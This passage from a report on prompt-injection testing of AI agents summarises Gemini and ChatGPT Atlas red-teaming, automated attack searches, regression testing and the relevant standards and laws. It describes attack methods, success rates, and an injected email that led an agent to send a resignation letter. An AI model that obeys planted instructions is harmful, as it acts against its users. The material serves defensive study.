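Attackers also change their tactics. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. If the shop's filter test consists mainly of such commands, its result is now much less useful.

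### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has published the best example of why old attacks aren't enough. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked one version of its Gemini model and used the results to train the next.

In each test, a conversation contains a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a correctly formed tool call that sends the secret to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The team measured success on conversations it had not used to develop the attacks.

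Three programs searched for effective texts. TAP has a model write variations and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired tool call. Actor-Critic uses one model to write the text and another to suggest improvements, guided by the estimated probability of success. Beam Search adds random fragments and keeps any that raise this probability. Finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

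The team then turned the successful attacks into thousands of variants, paired them with safe responses and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the team could test whether the training also protected against attacks through a tool it hadn't covered.

First, the team replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that were also absent from the training data. The success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. The team then ran the three searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of the best text that each search found, in per cent:

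| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The training lowered the average of these rates from 89 to 42 per cent. But TAP found a text that worked 94.6 per cent of the time with the calendar tool. It needed 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, half as many as against the older model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

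The gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent overstates the difference, because the first figure covers a large set of attacks and the second covers only the best text in one scenario. But a real attacker would also use their best text, so the second figure is more useful to a risk owner.

Old attacks are still worth keeping because they can work better than new ones. Shi and colleagues also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, each against all three searches. In 8 of the 24 comparisons, attack texts developed without the defence worked better than those developed against it. The researchers suspect that some defences mislead the search program without making the model much safer.

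One of these defences was a warning, placed after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With Gemini 2.5, the warning reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. A developer who deleted it to tidy up the prompt could undo most of the protection without changing the model.

Google DeepMind tested its own model and chose which scenarios to publish. The tests used invented conversations and left out the further safeguards in Google's products, so the rates don't describe what a Gemini user would face.

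Google has since described a wider programme for Workspace, its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists four sources of new attacks: human testers, automated attacks, a reward scheme for outside researchers, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. Software then generates variants, some for training the defences and some for checking them. To measure a defence's effect, the team attacks applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is.

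### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can view web pages, click and type for a user. OpenAI trained an attack model that learns from its successes and failures. Before submitting an attack, the model can test it in a simulator and use the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage in finding weaknesses first.

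The attack model found a new class of prompt injection. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. OpenAI's account is evidence that the process can find and address serious attacks, but it includes no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer the agent became.

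In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI used new test environments, but it had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate partly measures resistance to a familiar attacker.

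Attacks through outside content succeeded more often than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates against three GPT-5.6 models of 3.77 per cent (Sol), 3.32 per cent (Terra) and 2.94 per cent (Luna). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts at the 3.77 per cent rate would have a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1 per cent at the rate for direct attacks. The mail assistant's team should therefore use the rate for outside content.

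*ReSI* (2026) describes a general form of this cycle. In each round, attack methods draw on a pool of risky requests to attack the current model. The attacks that produce unsafe responses then guide an automated search for a better way to train the model. Both the pool and the set of methods can grow between rounds. If neither grew, later rounds would mostly measure how well the model had learned to resist the same methods and requests.

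### What to redo after each change

A team has four ways to keep an assessment current:

- Full reassessment: the team repeats both phases, beginning with the system's boundary.
- Partial reassessment: the team revises the entries that a change affects and designs new attacks on those parts.
- Automated regression tests: a program repeats known attacks to see whether an old weakness has returned.
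- Monitoring in use: software records what the live system does and alerts staff to unusual events.

The shop could use the following schedule. It is a worked example, and laws or contracts may require more.

| Event | Part of the identification phase to redo | Tests to rerun | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version changes | Entries that rely on the model's behaviour | Regression tests, ordinary tasks and new adaptive attacks on the worst threats | Partial |
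| The shop fine-tunes the model | The same entries, plus poisoning and leaks of training data | The same tests, plus attempts to extract training data | Partial |
| Someone edits the system prompt or filter | Entries that rely on the edited part | Regression tests, plus adaptive attacks if the edit changes a control | Regression or partial |
| The agent gains a tool, a permission or a memory | Data flow diagram, new threats, attack chains and impact | New attacks that use the addition or aim at it | Partial |
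| Outsiders gain access to a data source | Trust boundaries and likelihood | Instructions planted in that source | Partial |
| Customers, languages or order values change markedly | Likely attackers, likelihood and impact | Attacks in new languages; the clerk's approvals at the new workload | Partial |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Whether the shop meets its preconditions | The published attack, then versions adapted to the shop | Partial |
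| An attack succeeds in live use | The entry concerned and others with the same cause | The real attack and variants of it | Partial |
| A supplier updates an ordinary software package | Inventory and known vulnerabilities | Regression tests | Regression |
| The shop redesigns the agent, changes supplier or goes a year without a full reassessment | Everything | A new test plan, including open-ended testing | Full |

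The annual limit catches small changes that add up. A dozen harmless-looking edits to the prompt might never trigger more than regression tests, even though together they change the shop's agent into one that nobody has studied as a whole. If an event isn't in the table, the team should do at least a partial reassessment when it lets new text reach the model, gives the agent a new action or removes a control.

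### Regression tests

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack testers discover into an automated test and requiring each new version to pass the whole set before release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends making such testing part of the process developers use to build and release software, and using failures to revise training, policies and the rules for using tools.

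A pass is harder to define for a language model than for the payment software, which should block a refund above the limit every time, because the model's outputs vary from run to run. According to earlier research that Lempinen and colleagues cite, most test tools still treat each run as an isolated event. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, a team needs 14 runs of an attack that works 20 per cent of the time, and 59 runs of one that works 5 per cent of the time.

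A rule that no attack may succeed causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shop has 300 known attacks, runs each ten times, and every run has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. At least one attack would then succeed in about 95 per cent of test sessions, so the rule would block almost every release. The shop can instead require zero successes where software enforces the limit, and set a maximum success rate, based on the possible harm, where the model decides.

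Small increases are hard to detect. By the sample-size rule of thumb used earlier, the shop would need about 800 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise from 1 to 3 per cent. Automated tests make that many attempts practical, but they only repeat known attacks.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody announced, especially in how customers behave and what attackers try. The *Lifecycle* survey lists useful records, including the model version, the documents retrieved, the details of each tool call, filter scores, human approvals and unusual rises in tool calls. For the shop, these records would show that customers had begun to send photographs of receipts, or that one account had triggered nine failed refund requests in an hour.

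The same records can contain private messages. The survey advises collecting as little as possible, restricting access, setting a deletion date and removing sensitive details. A log of every customer email would itself be a valuable target and would need its own entry in the register.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that false alarms tire staff and can hide a real incident. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 emails a day, of which two are attacks. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary emails would raise about 20 false alarms a day and, on average, fewer than two correct ones. The shop could instead raise an alarm only when a flagged email leads to an attempted payment, which would leave staff far fewer alarms to review.

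A log that shows no attacks is weak evidence of safety, because any attack the detector misses is recorded as an ordinary refund. The shop can check a random sample of refunds by hand to estimate how many false refunds it has missed.

### The cost of repeated testing

Matching the scope of each reassessment to the change reduces the workload, which is a common objection to reassessing a system every time something changes. If the shop made 24 changes a year and spent 20 days on a full reassessment after each, it would need 480 days of work. If instead one change required a full reassessment, five required partial ones of three days each, and 18 required only regression tests and half a day to review the results, the total would be 44 days.

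That is still a lot of work for a small shop. The shop could reduce it by making fewer changes, releasing several at once or giving the agent fewer powers. An agent that can only answer questions about parcels needs far less testing than one that can pay refunds.

In *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), experts ranked areas of AI security by cost-effectiveness. They placed specifications for rigorous red teaming second, and a framework for managing an agent's risks throughout its life, with continuous monitoring, fourth. These rankings are opinions about where the whole field should invest and don't measure what a company would save. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell red teaming or agent monitoring, which the report discloses.

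### Defences that fit the test too closely

Repeated testing can make a defence look better without improving it much. This may happen because developers tune the defence to attacks they have already seen, or by chance alone. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its filter on the same 100 hostile emails. Each version has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, and its misses are random. There is a 92 per cent chance that at least one version will miss two or fewer emails. The shop would probably choose that version and report a miss rate of 2 per cent or less, although the version is no better than the others.

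The usual remedy is to hide some tests from the developers. Google DeepMind separated the tools, conversations and secrets it used for training from those it used for testing. This is stricter than randomly splitting variants of one attack between training and testing, because a filter could detect a hidden variant by its similarity to those in training.

Once the shop's developers have seen a hidden test email and repaired the weakness it exposed, the email belongs in the regression set, and the tester has to write a new hidden one. She should also design some new attacks after the developers finish, so that nobody could have prepared for them.

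Outside testers can supply attacks that a company hasn't thought of. OpenAI writes that work with the UK AI Security Institute led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also reports that the institute found jailbreaks that worked generally against its monitoring.

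### Suppliers who change the model without notice

The shop can't start a reassessment after a change it doesn't know about. Chen and colleagues described OpenAI's updates in 2023 as opaque, but the company also offered developers dated versions of its models. If the supplier offers a fixed version, the shop can use it until the team has tested the next one.

A fixed version doesn't receive new safety training, and a customer who had stayed with Gemini 2.0 would have missed the improvements in Gemini 2.5. Suppliers may also withdraw old versions or change the filters around them. The shop should therefore ask for a contract that gives it notice of changes and time to test them.

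The shop can also look for unannounced changes itself. *ChatLog* (2023) describes putting the same questions to ChatGPT every month, and some every day, to track how its answers changed. The shop could send its agent the same 50 emails each night in the test environment, some harmless and some hostile, and compare the agent's actions from night to night.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of questions on which two versions of a model give different final answers. This measure suits the shop because nobody needs to know the right answers to use it. On one arithmetic task, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. A model's answers can also vary when nobody has changed it, so the shop should first run the emails several times on the same version to learn how much variation is normal. A result outside that range would then trigger the full regression set.

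### Findings that arrive faster than repairs

Automated attackers can produce successful attacks faster than developers can fix them. If testers report ten a week and developers fix six, the backlog grows by about 200 in a year. More testing then seems pointless, because the developers already know about more problems than they can fix.

However, the count may overstate the repair work needed. Two hundred successful emails might all depend on one missing approval, so a single control would stop most of them. This is why Google's staff check for duplicates and classify each attack before assigning it. The shop can group findings by cause and fix the cause that allows the most harm first.

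A quick restriction can limit the risk until a lasting repair is ready. Gavish describes a central set of rules for user confirmation, web addresses and combinations of tools, which Google can change faster than it can retrain a model. The shop could likewise require approval for every refund, or switch off the refund tool, while its developers work on a better control.

If a quick fix blocks only a particular wording, it should be listed in the register with an owner and an expiry date. If the backlog keeps growing, the risk owner should stop adding tools until the developers catch up, since each new tool would bring more findings.

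## What do standards and laws require of each phase?

So far, the shop has decided for itself when to list threats, when to attack its agent and when to start again. Standards and laws dictate some of these decisions, but their requirements are much firmer for the identification phase than for the adversarial phase.

ETSI, a European standards body, publishes EN 304 223, a security standard for AI. The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. NIST offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and has been adapting its security guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

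| Text | Identify threats? | Attack the defences? | Repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Yes | Testing required, but not expressly by attack | Threat modelling after a change of settings; new tests after a major update only recommended |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Testing required, but not expressly by attack | Yes, throughout the system's life |
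| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes | The article sets no interval |
| NIST's framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for AI risks | No | Yes, at planned intervals and before significant changes |

Only the AI Act is a law. For the two standards, "yes" means an organisation must do the work to claim that it follows the standard.

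### "Shall" and "should" in EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It applies to systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

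ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025. It became a European Standard in December, after a consultation that involved the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Adoption does not make the standard compulsory for companies, but a customer can require it in a contract.

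The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys or maintains one. The shop is a system operator, and it is probably also a developer because it built an agent around a rented model.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a customer's contract requires the shop to conform to EN 304 223 and the shop has skipped a "shall", it has broken the contract. If it has skipped a "should", it can still claim to conform. The provisions on the two phases divide as follows:

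| Activity | Verb |
|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage the risks | Shall |
| Keep an inventory of assets and how they connect | Shall |
| Repeat threat modelling when someone adds or updates a setting | Shall |
| Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI | Should |
| Test every model, application and system before release | Shall |
| Test again as the operator, before deployment | Shall |
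| Use independent testers with relevant skills | Should |
| Give the operator the developer's test findings | Should |
| Carry out new security testing after a major update | Should |

The requirement to repeat threat modelling covers any new or updated "setting or configuration option" at any stage of the system's life, with no exception for small changes. If the shop raises the refund limit from fifty to eighty euros, it has to consider how that affects its risks. The standard doesn't require it to redo the threat model from scratch, so a reviewed register entry might be enough.

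Other requirements apply directly to agents. The shop has to give its agent only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of each one. A developer has to manage the extra risk from functions the system doesn't use, such as image input in a model that is needed only for text. Images were the weak point of one model that Microsoft's red team attacked. When a person serves as a control, the organisation has to design, verify and maintain the technical measures that support that person. The clerk who approves refunds in four seconds would therefore be a problem under the standard as well as in practice.

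The ETSI standard is less exact about testing. Developers must ensure that a system has been tested "as part of a security assessment process", but the standard doesn't require the tests to include an attack. A separate provision requires developers and operators to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks. It would be hard to show this without attacking the system, but the shop could argue that a design review and a run of old test emails met both provisions.

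The recommendation to use independent testers is important because an organization that ignores it can still conform, even if the developer who wrote the filter is the only person who tests it.

ETSI says that developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. That is only a recommendation, but ETSI requires developers to test every model they release, and an updated model is arguably a new release. Operators also have to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the shop can't simply rely on its supplier's results. A supplier that wanted to avoid new tests could argue that its update wasn't a new model, or wasn't "major", which ETSI doesn't define.

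### How an assessor would check conformance

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to help with such disputes. EN 304 223 describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. An assessor needs this guidance because many provisions don't specify what evidence to accept. For example, to check that the shop has "analysed threats", she could accept a page of notes or insist on a data flow diagram with a threat for every arrow.

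In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development, although the standard already referred to it. ETSI also lists the document as a reference that may be useful but isn't required for conformance. Two assessors could therefore use different methods and reach different verdicts on the same system.

A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 008, deals with repetition. ETSI (2026) presents it as an alternative to audits at a single point in time. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains the method, which works in cycles:

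1. The organisation gathers the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
2. It turns them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check.
3. A schedule or an event, such as a model update, starts a cycle.
4. Software collects evidence from logs, test results and samples of data, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. The organisation updates its record of which requirements the system meets, corrects any failures and checks the corrections in the next cycle.

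The organisation can review the results itself or give outside auditors access to them. In the shop, the 50 emails a program sends the agent every night could supply some of the evidence. The method suits regression tests well but is less suited to adaptive attacks, because software can compare a success rate with a threshold but can't judge whether the tester tried hard enough. The organisation also derives the thresholds itself, so a company that chooses lenient ones can pass every cycle.

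### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a program that ranks job applicants is. An attacker could try to manipulate that program in much the same way, by hiding an instruction in a CV.

Article 9 requires the provider to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them and use data from the system's operation to look for others. This is close to the identification phase, but it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A leak of applicants' medical details by the ranking program would clearly count, but the provider would not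 have to consider theft of its model if the loss were purely commercial.

The same article requires tests before the system goes on the market. The provider must define the measurements and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. For the ranking program, a threshold might be that fewer than one in 200 CVs with a hidden instruction move up the list. The provider must also judge that the residual risk is acceptable.

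For security, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A CV with a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model err, though the article doesn't name prompt injection.

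Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 mentions red teaming. However, the tests under Article 9 have to show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The most natural reading is that a provider needs to attack its system, because it can't measure resistance to attack any other way. A provider could plausibly argue that the Act lets it choose the test and that analysing the design is enough for a small statistical model. That argument is much weaker for a language model, because nobody can predict from the design how it will respond to a new wording.

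The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. This duty to repeat the work is firmer than the one in EN 304 223. However, for recruitment and most other uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so usually no outsider checks the result before the system goes on sale.

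These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

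EN 304 223 could help a provider prepare for the Act. ETSI presents it as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has published a mapping between ETSI's work and the Act. But a joint committee of two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. A provider gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following standards that the European Commission has formally cited for that purpose, so a certificate for EN 304 223 may not have that effect.

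### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The clearest duty to test by attack applies to only a few companies, those that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

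This article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, either the company's own staff or outsiders can do the testing.

The duty in Article 55 covers the model and aims to find and reduce systemic risks. A supplier could test thoroughly whether its model helps people make biological weapons and learn nothing about whether a polite email in Portuguese gets a refund from the shop's agent. The shop therefore can't use its supplier's compliance as evidence for its own register.

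The Commission also lets companies use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk for their models and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. Outsiders can then compare a company's results with its limits, but the company chooses those limits.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions. An organisation governs its AI work by assigning responsibility, maps the context and risks, measures those risks, and manages them by priority. Mapping corresponds to much of the identification phase, and measurement includes evaluating a system's security and resilience. NIST intends organisations to repeat these functions throughout a system's life.

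The framework also covers matters beyond security, such as fairness and transparency. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific about attacks. It suggests red teaming to assess resistance to threats such as prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. Both documents are voluntary, and the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

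NIST's Cyber AI Profile is one of two newer projects that deal specifically with security. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework already includes recording the threats to an organisation and using security tests to find improvements, so both phases fit within it. The draft isn't binding, and a team that cites it should check for a later version and record which one it used.

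The control overlays could have more force because they build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed five for AI, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and developers. The paper set out the plan but did not include finished controls.

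The existing catalogue treats the two phases differently. Its risk assessment control applies to federal systems at every impact level, and agencies must update the assessment at an interval they choose and when the system changes significantly. Its penetration testing control applies by default only to systems whose failure would cause severe harm, and each agency decides how often to test. An overlay for AI agents could extend penetration testing to less critical systems. This would make sense for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because its exposure to attack may be high even if the agency has rated its impact as moderate.

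### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management cycle

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that build or use AI. According to ISMS.online's *how a new code of practice could help mitigate ai risk*, the standard is meant to help them establish, implement, maintain and continually improve an AI management system.

This is a cycle in which the organisation sets objectives and assesses its AI risks, puts controls in place, audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects what went wrong. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. An outside body can certify that the organisation does all this.

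ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for checking that an AI system works as intended, but doesn't require anyone to attack it. The shop could earn a certificate with a well-kept register, annual reviews and a filter that nobody had ever tried to get past. According to ISMS.online, David Cockcroft of ISOQAR, a company that sells these certificates, considers the standard the best fit for organisations that want to comply with the British code behind EN 304 223. It fits the parts about responsibility, training and review well, but a certificate is evidence about the shop's management and doesn't show what its agent will do with a hostile email.

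### How hard, how often and how good?

None of these texts specifies how skilled the attacker in a test should be or how much they should know about the defences, though these choices can greatly change the result. In CAISI's test of agent hijacking, newly written attacks succeeded far more often than known ones. A company that ran only known attacks could still truthfully report that it had tested its agent before release, as EN 304 223 requires.

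The number of attempts is also unspecified. Suppose two suppliers test similar agents before release, one with 20 attempts and the other with 2,000, and every attempt fails. Both suppliers could put the same sentence about testing in their conformance documents. But by the calculation used for the mail assistant, the first result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent per attempt, and the second with up to 0.15 per cent. The upper bound on the chance that at least one of an attacker's 20 independent attempts succeeds is 95 per cent for the first agent and 3 per cent for the second.

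The texts mostly leave organisations to decide what result is good enough. ETSI tells operators to choose controls according to their "corporate risk tolerance" and cost. It adds that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls. The AI Act requires thresholds for high-risk systems but does not set their values.

There are good reasons to leave the numbers out. A limit that suits a refund agent could be unsafe for a program that controls a hospital pump. Standards also take years to revise, while attacks change within months, and a fixed set of attacks would encourage developers to train against it. The drawback is that the company with the most to gain from an easy test designs it, and its customers can't compare its result with other companies' results.

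A standard or law can require a minimum amount of testing without setting a pass mark. TIBER-EU does this for banks, requiring at least three scenarios and twelve weeks of attack. An AI standard could likewise require every company to state, before testing begins, which attacker it will imitate, how many attempts it will make and what result would count as failure. Article 9 of the EU AI Act already requires part of this, because thresholds must be set before testing.

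ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers "test adequacy criteria", which testers can use to track their progress and decide when to stop, according to a summary in KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, a standards catalogue from a research centre in Cyprus. For the shop, one criterion might be that a tester has attacked every entry rated medium or higher in each language its customers use. This would prevent the shop from stopping after the easy tests, but it measures coverage, not how well the agent resisted the attacks.

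Buyers can use contracts to set more specific requirements than the standards do. For example, a retailer that wants to buy the shop's agent could require that an outside tester who has read the filter's code make 600 new attempts, that no false refund go out, and that the tester repeat the exercise whenever the model changes.
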